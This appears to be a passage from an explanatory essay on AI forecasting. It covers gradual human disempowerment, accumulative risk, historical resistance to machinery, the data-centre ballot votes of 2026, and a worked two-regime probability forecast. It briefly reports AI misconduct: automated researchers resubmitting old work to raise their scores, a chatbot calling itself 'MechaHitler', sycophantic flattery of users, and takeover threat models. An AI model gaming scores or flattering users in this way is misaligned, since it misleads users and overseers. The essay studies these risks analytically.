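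Ricardo saw the economic side of the problem in 1821, when he wrote that if machinery could do all the work, "there would be no demand for labour." Suppose a company earns $10 million a day and 80% of that depends on its staff. A strike costs it $8 million a day. If AI does most of the work and only 5% of earnings still depends on people, a strike costs $500,000 a day. But if everything else stops without those few people, as an airline stops without its pilots, their strike can still cost the full $10 million. Partial automation can therefore give the remaining workers more power, and they lose their influence only when the company can manage without them.

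Political economists can fairly answer that this is an extreme case of their own theory, since they already study rulers who don't need their subjects' money. Governments that live on oil revenue need fewer taxes, and many scholars think this helps explain why so few of them are democracies. Others dispute the link, and Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. The lesson would be to secure people's rights while they still have influence.

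Acemoglu and Johnson would add that society can choose AI that creates tasks for people. This reply works only while people do some of the new tasks better or more cheaply than AI. A company with strong AGI could have it do the new computer work too, and would have no commercial reason to hire a person instead. Nineteenth-century wages recovered when adding machines still required more workers. That recovery is weak evidence about an economy where adding machines doesn't require more workers, though the political theory that explains it may still apply.

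### Aims that no owner chose

AI systems don't always do what their owners want, although arguments about ownership usually assume that tools do. Chen's automated researchers sometimes resubmitted old work for another chance at a high score, and xAI had no obvious reason to want its chatbot to call itself "MechaHitler". Commercial pressure may explain why xAI released an untested update, but to explain what the chatbot then wrote, we have to look at how the company trained and instructed it. These failures were brief and people noticed them, but an owner's interests would explain even less about a more capable system that kept pursuing an aim its owner didn't want.

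Farrell and Shalizi offer a way to bring such cases back into political economy. Markets and bureaucracies have no intentions either, but they can still damage people's lives, and people have long talked about them as if they were scheming. The 2008 financial crisis, for example, was a disaster that no bank wanted. The Mamluks are a precedent for instruments of power that acquire aims of their own. Egypt's sultans bought these enslaved soldiers to secure their rule, and in 1250 the Mamluks took the throne.

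These precedents show that unintended results are not new, but the usual remedies depend on human motives. An employer can promise a bonus or threaten dismissal, and a court can imprison a fraudulent banker. These remedies have no obvious equivalent for an AI system. However, a company can retrain its model or switch it off, which a sultan could not do with his guards. The value of this advantage depends on whether the company can detect the unwanted aim and reliably remove it, which we can't learn by studying who owns the company.

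Chatbots often agree with users who are wrong. A company might tolerate this flattery because flattered users come back, or because it doesn't know how to stop it without making the model worse, so it can be hard to tell whether the cause is the owner's interest or a failure of control. A regulator could find out by fining companies for flattery. If the flattery quickly disappeared, the companies had been able to fix it all along, but if it continued despite heavy fines and serious efforts to remove it, the problem would lie mainly in the technology.

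## Test an argument that ordinary pressures could end human control

People who make arguments about ownership usually expect those who are powerful now to stay in charge. Kulveit and colleagues think that even the powerful could lose control, without a sudden jump in capability or an AI system that tries to seize power. The motives in their account are ordinary, which fits the continuity framing. Companies want to cut costs, governments want to keep up with rivals, and people like a companion with endless patience. But the outcome fits the discontinuity framing, because it would be new for humanity as a whole to lose most of its say over its future.

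### How people could lose their influence

Institutions serve people partly because people force them to, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on institutions' need for workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. An institution that treated these people too badly eventually stopped working. This protection is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

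In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Most production therefore follows what people want to buy, and most people can afford to buy things because they work. If AI could do almost every task more cheaply, wages would no longer give people this influence over production. Expectations could speed up this change. A student who thinks AI will soon do accounting has little reason to train as an accountant, and the resulting shortage gives firms another reason to use AI.

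People might still get richer for a while, through shares or government payments, even as they lost influence over economic decisions. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until some people couldn't afford necessities.

Culture has also depended on people. A belief that ruins the community holding it tends to die out too, which limits how harmful beliefs can become. AI systems could remove this limit by creating and spreading ideas among themselves. A small example is "Sydney", an erratic personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies could then adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

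Governments depend on people for more than taxes and military service. Clerks, judges and police officers interpret the rules they apply and can hesitate to enforce cruel ones. If AI did their work, a government would need the cooperation of fewer people. It could also use AI to detect protests and stop them before they grew.

Using one institution to correct another can create new problems. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would fix the economic problem but make citizens more vulnerable politically, because they would depend on the government for money while the government no longer depended on taxes from their work. Companies could meanwhile spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

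This argument holds only if AI becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly everything, including supervising other AI systems. It may also exaggerate how much people's influence depends on their being needed. Retired people in rich democracies do little paid work and don't serve in the army, yet governments spend more on them than on almost any other group, partly because they vote in large numbers. A defender can answer that their votes count only because working-age officials, judges and soldiers uphold elections. So the example of retired people shows that one group can keep its influence without being economically useful, but not that everyone could do so at once.

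Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how likely any of this is. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result. He placed 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040. This is a personal judgement, and there are no past cases to check it against.

### Small harms and a large shock

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a sudden catastrophe whose causes build up slowly. Many smaller harms from AI weaken society until it can't recover from a shock it would once have survived. Kasirzadeh contrasts this "accumulative" risk with "decisive" risk, in which a single superintelligent system causes the catastrophe.

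Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, and people censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Then a cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any news source start to riot, and governments are too busy at home to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

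A society's weakness can matter more than the size of the shocks it faces. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a society faces ten serious shocks in a century. If it has a 99% chance of surviving each one, it has about a 90% chance of surviving all ten. If accumulated damage lowers its chance of surviving each shock to 90%, its chance of surviving all ten falls to about 35%, even though the shocks are no larger.

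The 2040 story is a thought experiment, and each step needs its own evidence. It also matters whether societies repair the damage between shocks. Kasirzadeh admits that researchers don't yet know which warning signs would show that a society was losing its ability to recover.

In Kasirzadeh's account, society becomes visibly more fragile before it collapses. In Kulveit's, citizens might lose their influence while crime is low, public services are efficient and the economy is growing rapidly. Those conditions would therefore be evidence against Kasirzadeh's account but hardly any against Kulveit's.

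### What the two accounts leave out

Jedlička objects that every response in both accounts makes the danger worse, and that neither includes anything to counteract it, the way a thermostat turns the heating off when a room gets warm. He thinks at least four things could slow or redirect the process.

One is reinterpretation. People act on what they believe AI is doing, whether or not they are right. If the public blames AI for layoffs that bad management caused, politicians will still face demands to restrict AI.

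People may then organise. Jedlička mentions hunger strikes, attempts to poison training data, and the American screenwriters' strike of 2023, which won limits on the use of AI. He adds that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise more easily than earlier victims of automation did.

Early decisions can also be hard to reverse, which Jedlička calls *lock-in*. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute between railway companies over track width, and later builders mostly had to follow it. An early law on AI might last in the same way. Finally, Jedlička doubts that every country would follow the same path to disempowerment, because the European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI.

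Jedlička goes too far in claiming that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues contain only feedback that makes things worse. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk includes partial recoveries, and citizens in her account resist surveillance, though their governments respond with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues discuss many ways to intervene. A fairer complaint is that neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues estimate how strong the resistance would be, though Jedlička doesn't either.

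Some of Jedlička's four checks could also work in the opposite direction. Lock-in could entrench AI as easily as it could entrench limits on AI, and he himself imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose jobs and investments depend on AI's continued growth. Differences between countries protect people only if competition doesn't force the stricter countries to loosen their limits on AI.

### An upheaval before the technology

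Jedlička's "social singularity" is the abrupt change that people cause by acting on their expectation of superhuman AI. Their reaction has to be powerful enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so protests and slow regulation are not enough. The reaction could lead to a ban, in which case the prediction of superhuman AI would have helped to prevent it. It could also make governments hurry, or provoke an uprising whose failure strengthens the existing order for decades.

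Because the idea covers acceleration, restraint and failed revolt, almost any dramatic political event could seem to confirm it afterwards. A forecaster who uses it should say beforehand which reaction they expect and by when. The forecaster should also check that people are reacting to AI they expect in the future rather than to harms they already suffer.

### Did machine-breaking work?

Jedlička's main historical evidence for resistance is the Luddites of 1811–12 and the Swing Riots of 1830–34. He concedes that the direct impact of such revolts often didn't last, but these two had quite different results.

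The Luddites were several groups of textile workers with different complaints. In Nottinghamshire, stocking-makers broke frames of a type more than two hundred years old, because employers were using them to make shoddy goods and cut pay. In Yorkshire, skilled cloth finishers called croppers attacked machines that did their job. In Lancashire, crowds attacked power looms. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers, Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime, and the authorities at York hanged seventeen men in January 1813. Some stocking-makers won temporary pay rises, but the croppers lost their trade. By one count, the number of mechanical shears in Yorkshire rose from about 100 in 1806 to more than 1,400 in 1817.

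The Swing rioters were farm labourers who began breaking threshing machines in Kent in August 1830. Threshing by hand had been their main winter work. The revolt spread across southern and eastern England within months, and the courts hanged nineteen people and transported nearly 500 to Australia. Yet many farmers did not replace the broken machines. In *Captain Swing* (1969), the history that Jedlička cites, Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged this the most effective machine-breaking movement of the century. Steam-powered threshing became common only around the 1850s, so the labourers may have delayed mechanised threshing by about twenty years.

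They were poorer and less organised than the croppers, but the machines they attacked were less valuable to their owners. Winter labour was cheap, and farmers paid local taxes to support the men the machines put out of work. Mill owners saved much more by replacing croppers, and their competitors were already doing so. This is discouraging for Jedlička, since companies and governments expect AI to give them a large advantage.

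In both cases mechanisation eventually happened, so resistance changed only the timing. That still mattered to a labourer who kept his winter work for twenty years. The political effects may have lasted longer. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that places close to the Swing Riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831, and the Reform Act passed the following year. The Act didn't give farm labourers the vote, and a new Poor Law in 1834 made it harder for them to get help. But the Reform Act began the series of reforms through which later workers gained political power.

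### The data-centre votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres and sided against the industry on 40. They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped them, according to *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026). *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that voters in Piqua, Ohio, also removed the mayor and two city commissioners, who had backed a $1 billion data centre for Meta. Democrats who had campaigned against the building boom won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

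These results support Jedlička's claim that people won't simply watch as AI spreads. The score of 40 to 1 probably exaggerates the opposition, because such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised. An exit poll gives a broader picture, with 76% of voters saying they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

The votes are weaker evidence for a social singularity. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes them to anger over utility bills and pollution, which people can feel without believing in superhuman AI. Expectations did contribute indirectly, since companies are building so many data centres to meet the demand they expect for much more capable AI.

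It is too early to know whether the votes will change how much companies build or only when and where. In Trenton, Ohio, about 80% of voters supported a ban on data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. The developer Prologis, which is building a 250-megawatt data centre there, sued nine days after the vote. It says it has already spent over $42 million and that the city can't withdraw permits already granted. In Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, planners approved a data centre under the old rules because the developers had applied before the city tightened them. Lock-in can therefore protect whoever acts first, including the industry.

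The national pattern is similar. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) estimated just before the election that the twenty leading states would add 33.8 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2027, and that construction had begun on about three quarters of it. It forecast that the country would add 62.2 gigawatts in 2028, but construction had not begun on most of that capacity.

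Goldman Sachs estimates that the states likely to impose restrictions have about 45% of planned American capacity. If these states account for the same share of the 2028 additions, all of them stop construction for that year, and companies build nothing extra elsewhere, the country would still add about 34 gigawatts. That is roughly as much as the leading states will add in 2027, so even in this extreme case construction would continue, though it would stop growing.

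Some of the limits could last. Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure* reports that 88% of voters in Monterey Park approved a ban that only another public vote can reverse. Resistance can also return after a defeat. MultiState's *2026 Legislative Session Dates* describes how Maine's governor vetoed a pause on construction earlier in 2026. By November, according to The Information's *Blue Wave Could Engulf Data Center Industry*, Maine was one of twelve states where the winning or leading candidate for governor had called for a pause.

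### The leverage people are losing

Kulveit and colleagues can accept all of this evidence because they think resistance works through the same leverage that AI would take away. A protest worries a government whose police might sympathise with the crowd. When Luddites attacked a Yorkshire mill in April 1812, one of the soldiers defending it refused to fire, reportedly because he might hit his brothers. Human officials still counted the votes in 2026, and human judges will hear the Prologis case, so successful resistance today is consistent with gradual disempowerment.

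They also expect most limits on AI to be "stopgaps". The more money or power people give up by keeping a limit, the more reason they have to get around it.

A simple model shows how both sides could be right at different times. Let $a$ be the share of society's work that AI does. Suppose people's grievances grow in proportion to $a$, while their leverage is the share of work that still needs them:

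$$\text{resistance} = a \times (1 - a)$$

Resistance is 0.09 when AI does 10% of the work, rises to 0.25 at 50%, and falls back to 0.09 at 90%. In the first half, Jedlička would seem to be right, because each advance in AI provokes more opposition. Kulveit's prediction would come true in the second half, when people have more to complain about but less power to resist.

Expectations could change this pattern. If AI did only 10% of the work but people were already as alarmed as if it did half, resistance would be 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. That is almost twice the highest level possible if people reacted only to what had already happened. A social singularity might therefore be most effective if it came early, while people still had nearly all their leverage.

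The model assumes that leverage falls steadily, which may be wrong. A few workers whom nobody can replace may keep a great deal of it, as the last section's example of the airline pilots showed. People can also use their leverage to pass laws that outlast it. Whether such laws would hold depends on who enforces them. A right to human review of government decisions, for example, would do little to protect people if the reviewers approved whatever an AI system recommended.

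### Evidence that would separate the accounts

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of national output, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. These would measure how much is being handed over to AI, but a rise in all three wouldn't settle the dispute, because Jedlička also expects AI to spread. It would be more informative to find out whether resistance still works where organisations have stopped needing people.

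| What to observe | Evidence for gradual disempowerment | Evidence for Jedlička |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes in jobs that AI can largely do | Workers win less often as AI improves | Workers keep winning, or secure lasting legal protection |
| Data-centre limits passed in 2026 | Companies win exemptions or move, and total capacity soon returns to its forecast path | Limits spread, and capacity stays below that path for years |
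| Governments that get much of their revenue from AI companies | They respond less to voters than they did before | They respond as much as before |
| Countries with strict AI rules | They drop the rules to keep up with rivals | They keep the rules, and their use of AI remains different |

Strikes would provide the clearest comparison, because AI will affect some occupations years before others. Researchers could compare strikes by translators or programmers with strikes by nurses in the same country, under the same labour law. If unions began to lose strikes only in the occupations where AI had become a good substitute, that would support the claim about leverage. If they began to lose in all occupations at once, a recession or a hostile government would be a more likely cause.

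## Build one forecast from both framings

A forecaster who sees merit in both framings may still have to give a single number. A pension planner, for instance, has to assume what share of adults will be working in 2030 and can't wait for the two camps to agree. One way to get a number is to treat the framings as descriptions of two regimes, forecast each on its own assumptions, and weight the results by the chance of a switch from one regime to the other.

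### An outcome with a date

The prediction that AI will be catastrophic is too vague to score. In mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked more specifically whether an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62%, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) put it at 70%. People could still disagree about whether a disaster was "AI-driven", but they would have a specific event to assess.

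An official statistic leaves less to argue about. Suppose the planner asks whether the American labour force participation rate will be below 59% in December 2030. This rate is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one, and it was 62.6% in 2025. A fall to 59% would mean roughly ten million fewer people in the labour force than at the 2025 rate.

The measure is flawed because it falls as the population ages, whatever AI does, and still counts people who lose their jobs as long as they keep looking for work. The planner should also decide now how to score the question if nobody publishes the statistic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which surveyed economists and other groups between October 2025 and February 2026, some respondents remarked that the United States might no longer exist in a radically changed world.

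### Base rates and the quarrel over them

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was working with a team in Israel on a school textbook about decision-making. Each member estimated that it would take about two years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years, although his own estimate had been as hopeful as everyone else's. The book took eight years. In an interview discussed by the Conversable Economist (2023), Kahneman retold the story as the origin of reference-class forecasting.

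The team's first estimates came from the *inside view*, which means forecasting from the details of the case, such as how many chapters are left. The expert's memory supplied the *outside view*, which means setting aside most of those details and forecasting from how similar cases turned out. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* traces the terms to a 1993 paper by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo.

For the planner's question, the obvious reference class is the American record since 1948. The annual participation rate has never fallen by more than about 2.8 points in five years, and it would have to fall by more than 3.6. That makes none out of fifteen separate five-year periods. A common way to turn such a record into a probability is Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

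$$\frac{0+1}{15+2} \approx 6\%$$

Someone who thinks AI will be a far better worker than any earlier machine would choose other cases. After German monetary union in 1990, East German firms suddenly had to compete with much more productive ones, and employment there fell by about a third between 1989 and 1993. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell further, from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960, or about a fifth every five years. So the base rates range from almost no chance of a large fall to near certainty, depending mostly on the choice of reference class.

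Using several reference classes doesn't settle the disagreement. Makrehchi compares AI with nuclear weapons for its risks, with the Industrial Revolution for its economic effects, and with personal computers, the internet and mobile phones for its spread. He finds no true singularity in history, since societies eventually absorbed even the most violent changes. That is a fair summary of the historical record, but the record couldn't include a catastrophe that nobody survived.

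In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), Kokotajlo complained instead that he had heard people use "outside view" for many different things, including counting past cases, extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, and distrusting any idea that sounds like science fiction. He thought the good reputation of counting past cases was spreading to the rest, and asked people to drop the phrase and name the method. He also quoted someone who said we must use the outside view because no one has seen an AGI takeoff. Kokotajlo thought this was exactly backwards, since the outside view would work best if there had been many takeoffs to count.

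One reviewer of the post objected that people misuse plenty of good words, and that remembering to take an outside view had often improved their own forecasts. Forecasting tournaments provide some evidence that it helps. The Good Judgment Project gave volunteers about an hour of training that included advice on comparison classes, and their error scores fell by 6 to 11% (Kokotajlo 2019, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*). But most of the questions concerned events within about a year, many of them with plenty of precedents, so the result is much weaker evidence about forecasting a technology with none.

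The two-regime method makes this disagreement somewhat less important, because the planner doesn't have to choose one reference class for AI as a whole. The American record since 1948 is a sensible guide to a world where AI remains a normal technology. East Germany is a better guide than that record, though still a poor one, to a world where a superior competitor has arrived.

### What counts as the switch

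Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* provides the boundary between the regimes. It grew out of a July 2025 workshop where members of both teams spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. Its first two points describe the regimes. Before strong AGI, a person whose task AI takes over can usually move to another task, and the work that AI can't yet do slows the whole process. Strong AGI would also be better than people at moving to the new tasks, so this limit on the pace of change would disappear. The dispute is therefore about whether and when the shift from one regime to the other will happen.

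The boundary between the two framings is blurry. *AI 2027* allows that AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI, especially if the last few jobs take a long time to automate. Narayanan and Kapoor think their framework might still be useful if strong AGI arrived more gradually.

Forecasters need a more precise target than "AGI", which was once a technical term but whose meaning has drifted, as Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* provides a test they can use. To pass, an AI system must be on sale and must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. A panel of experts must still vote on whether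 a system has passed, but the test gives them definite criteria.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that planners agree on triggers in advance, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, or automating more than half of AI research. Meeting a trigger should raise the estimated chance of a switch, but it doesn't mean the switch has happened. By Cotra's reading, one trigger has already been met, since she thinks Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". That fits poorly with the joint statement, which expected AI research before strong AGI to speed up, "but not dramatically so". It suggests that dramatic acceleration may begin during the first regime, before the switch.

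### A yearly chance

The simplest model treats each year as one attempt with the same chance of success. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) builds an estimate this way, using almost no detail about AI itself. Laplace's rule gives absurd answers here. Applied when AI research began in 1956, it would have given a 50% chance of AGI within one year and a 91% chance within ten.

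Davidson instead chose a starting chance from reference classes, including ambitious technologies that a serious field is trying to build and famous mathematical conjectures. His central figure was about 1 in 300 for the first year. Each year without success lowers the estimate for the next, as Epoch AI explains in its guide to the method. After 70 years without success, the chance is 1 in 370, or about 0.3%. Other versions of the model use growth in computing or research effort instead of calendar years and give higher figures. Davidson's central estimate was about 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%.

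Forecasts that use what is known about current systems are mostly higher. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it arrives, a 25% chance that it does so by 2039. Multiplying these gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The economists in the institute's other survey gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario, in which by 2030 AI outperforms every software engineer and runs companies as well as a competent chief executive. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029.

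The AI Futures Project's estimate is far higher than all of these. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows development.

To compare forecasts with different end dates, a forecaster can convert each one to a yearly chance:

$$\text{yearly chance} = 1 - (1 - P)^{1/n}$$

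Here $P$ is the chance over the whole period and $n$ is the number of years. Metaculus's 25% chance over about three years becomes 9% a year.

| Forecast | Stated chance | Yearly chance | Chance over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2021 | 8% by 2036 | 0.5% | 2% |
| AI experts, spring 2026 | 20% by 2039 | 2% | 8% |
| Economists, winter 2025–26 | 14% in 2030 | 3% | 11% |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | 25% by 2029 | 9% | 31% |
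| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 | 31–60% | 77–97% |

Part of the spread comes from the definitions. Metaculus requires general robotic abilities, while the experts' definition covers only non-physical work. The forecasts' dates also matter, because only the last one came after METR's assessment of Anthropic. The assumption of a constant yearly chance is crude too, since *AI 2027* predicts a burst of progress around one time rather than a steady risk. Even so, a forecaster who believes the first row would disagree with one who believes the last under any definition.

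### The weighted forecast

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the chance of a switch is 8% a year from the start of 2027 to the end of 2030. The chance of no switch in those four years is 0.92⁴, or about 72%, so the chance of a switch is about 28%.

Next come the two outcome chances. Without a switch, the planner puts the chance of participation below 59% at 2%. That is less than Laplace's 6%, because the rule is generous to things that have never happened and the Congressional Budget Office expects a rate of about 62% even in 2050. With a switch, the planner says 40%. This is not far from the view of the economists, whose median forecast for 2030 in the rapid scenario was 59.1%. The overall chance is then

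$$0.284 \times 40\% + 0.716 \times 2\% \approx 12.8\%$$

Nearly nine tenths of that figure comes from the regime the planner considers less likely, so the answer depends heavily on how likely the switch is. The answer would be about 3% with the yearly chance taken from Davidson, and 31% to 39% with the AI Futures Project's range.

The total depends just as much on the 40%, which is harder to defend. Even economists who were told to assume rapid progress gave an 80% range of 45.5% to 61% for participation in 2050, so some of them expected little change. The total would be 4.3% if the chance after a switch were 10%, and 24% if it were 80%.

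This version's most important omission is the timing of the switch. An AI system that passes the test in November 2030 could hardly put most office workers out of work by December. The economists also expected the effects to build up over time, with participation in the rapid scenario falling from 59.1% in 2030 to 55% in 2050. We can therefore assume that 40% is right only for a switch in the first year, and that a later switch has less time to take effect.

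| Switch occurs in | Chance | Chance of the outcome by December 2030 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8.0% | 40% | 3.2% |
| 2028 | 7.4% | 25% | 1.8% |
| 2029 | 6.8% | 10% | 0.7% |
| 2030 | 6.2% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Not by the end of 2030 | 71.6% | 2% | 1.4% |

The total falls to about 7%, a little over half the first answer. The correction would be much smaller for an outcome that strong AGI could cause within weeks, such as a major cyberattack, and larger for one that depends on new laws or buildings.

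The planner's uncertainty about the yearly chance only slightly changes the four-year chance of a switch. If the yearly chance is equally likely to be 1% or 15%, the average is still 8%, and the four-year chance is 26% instead of 28%.

In their AI as Normal Technology guide, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that people committed to one worldview find it hard to understand another. So a planner could reasonably ask each camp how likely the outcome is in its own regime, since that camp has thought hardest about how that world works, and ask people outside both camps how likely the switch is.

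### Why this isn't an average of opinions

Someone in a hurry might take the 2% and the 40% and split the difference. The plain average is 21%. Many forecasters prefer the *geometric mean of odds*, which converts each probability to odds, multiplies them and takes the square root:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.02}{0.98} \times \frac{0.40}{0.60}} \approx 0.1166$$

Odds of 0.1166 to 1 correspond to a probability of 10.4%, which is close to the 12.8% above only by luck. Neither average depends on the chance of a switch, so neither would change if the evidence for a switch doubled. The plain average amounts to assuming that the chance is 50%, and the geometric mean gives the same answer as assuming 22%.

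The 2% and the 40% don't conflict. One person could hold both, just as a doctor can say a patient has a 2% chance of dying without an infection and a 40% chance with one. They shouldn't be averaged, because averaging is for combining different answers to the same question.

Jaime Sevilla, a forecasting researcher, makes this distinction in *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts*. He recommends the geometric mean of odds for experts who have each taken everything into account, and says it beat the plain average and the median in the two large tests he knew of. For models with mutually exclusive assumptions, he recommends the mean of the probabilities. The forecast above is a mean of that kind, weighted 72% and 28% instead of equally.

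*Average probabilities, not log odds* disputes the default of taking the geometric mean of odds, even for experts' forecasts. In its example, one expert says 1% and another says 10%, so the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2% and the plain average gives 5.5%. If one of the two is right and you have no idea which, 5.5% is the correct answer. The choice matters most when one forecaster is extremely confident. Suppose one engineer puts the chance that a bridge will collapse today at 50%, and another puts it at one in a billion. The geometric mean of odds gives about one in 30,000, but most people would avoid the bridge, which fits better with the plain average of about 25%.

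Pooling is still useful for estimating the chance of the switch. Suppose three forecasters put the four-year chance at 8%, 31% and 77%. The plain average is 39% and the geometric mean of odds is 34%, so the planner's first calculation would give 17% or 15%, respectively. That difference is small compared with the effect of trusting one forecaster more than another. Sevilla likewise found that the weights people give to predictions seem to matter much more than the formula, and he suggests favouring recent forecasts and people with good records.

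### Common mistakes

The easiest mistake is to forecast only the more likely regime. In the example there is a 72% chance of no switch, so a planner might decide that AI will "probably be normal" and write down 2%, which is less than a sixth of the correct forecast. People make the same mistake in the other direction when they treat a vivid scenario such as *AI 2027* as a whole forecast.

Another mistake is to count one piece of evidence several times. After METR published its assessment of Anthropic, many well-known people shortened their timelines. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects their reactions. The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts forward, Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, and the safety researcher Paul Christiano thought AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. All three were largely responding to the same document, so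 treating their views as independent evidence would count METR's finding three times. Suppose that finding is twice as likely if a switch is coming by 2030 as it is otherwise. Counting it once raises a 28% chance of a switch to 44%, while counting it three times raises it to 76%.

Agreement between methods can mislead in the same way, because methods that share assumptions can all be wrong for the same reason. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimated when AI would be able to replace a leading company's programmers, using three starting points: METR's time horizons, the speed-up that AI gives programmers, and AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that the three gave nearly the same date "independently", and became slightly more confident. But all three fed into a single model, and the same few people had chosen the inputs. Less than three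 months later, the team calculated from METR's report that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the team's most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance.

A single switch for every sector and country is convenient but unrealistic, because the barriers to adoption that Narayanan describes differ between sectors. Software could enter the new regime years before hospitals do. The United States has only about two million software developers, so even if all of them left the labour force, participation would fall by less than one percentage point. A careful planner would give each large sector its own chance of switching and consider how closely the sectors are linked. If three sectors each have a 28% chance, the chance that all three switch is 2% if they are independent and 28% if they always switch together. A planner in another country would also need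 to ask whether local firms could buy or run the new systems.

Finally, there may be more than two regimes, since AI might automate research without setting off an explosion. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that even millions of virtual researchers could face delays, because some research steps have to happen one after another. If half of the 28% turned out like this, and the outcome had a 10% chance in that half, the planner's first total would drop from 12.8% to 8.5%.

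A deliberate slowdown is another possibility. The AI Futures Project intentionally excludes it from its forecasts, so anyone who uses them has to adjust for it. If a forecaster accepts a 50% chance of full white-collar automation before 2028 without a slowdown, but sees a 30% chance that governments or companies will prevent it, their forecast should be 35%.

The world after a switch could also take more than one form. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares published growth scenarios. In one, from the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, the economy grows by 30% a year or more, which would make it almost fourteen times as large within a decade. In another, from Yudkowsky, growth stays ordinary until a superintelligent system kills everyone. A planner who puts both under "switch" may get a reasonable total for the labour force but not learn which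 danger to prepare for.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* goes further and advises planners not to argue over precise probabilities, but to prepare for plausible and serious scenarios, particularly those nobody is ready for. That is good advice when preparation is cheap, but when it is expensive, somebody has to decide whether the scenario is likely enough to justify the cost, and even a rough probability helps.

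### Policies for either regime

A pause in AI development would be expensive, and whether it is worth the cost depends on the forecast. Lifland and colleagues called in November for an industry-wide pause, or at least a substantial slowdown, followed by an international agreement. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pause would cost society $10 billion in lost benefits if AI stayed normal and would prevent $40 billion of harm if a switch were coming. It would be worthwhile only if the chance of a switch were above 20%, so the example's 28% would justify a pause but the experts' 8% would not. A pause isn't among the policies that both teams endorsed in 2025.

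Most of the policies in the Asterisk statement would be useful on either side of the boundary. Both teams want AI companies to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors to examine systems during training as well as at the end. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers and legal safe harbours for outside researchers. If AI is normal, audits find ordinary defects, much as outside testing exposed the failures of Epic's sepsis tool. The same auditors may also be the first outsiders to see a switch if one is coming.

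Both teams also say that current AI systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. In the normal regime, this is because the systems are unreliable and a rare failure could be disastrous. After a switch, the greater worry is that a capable system with its own aims would be very hard to remove from control. The *AI 2027* team is open to handing over some decisions one day, after rigorous proof that the systems are safe.

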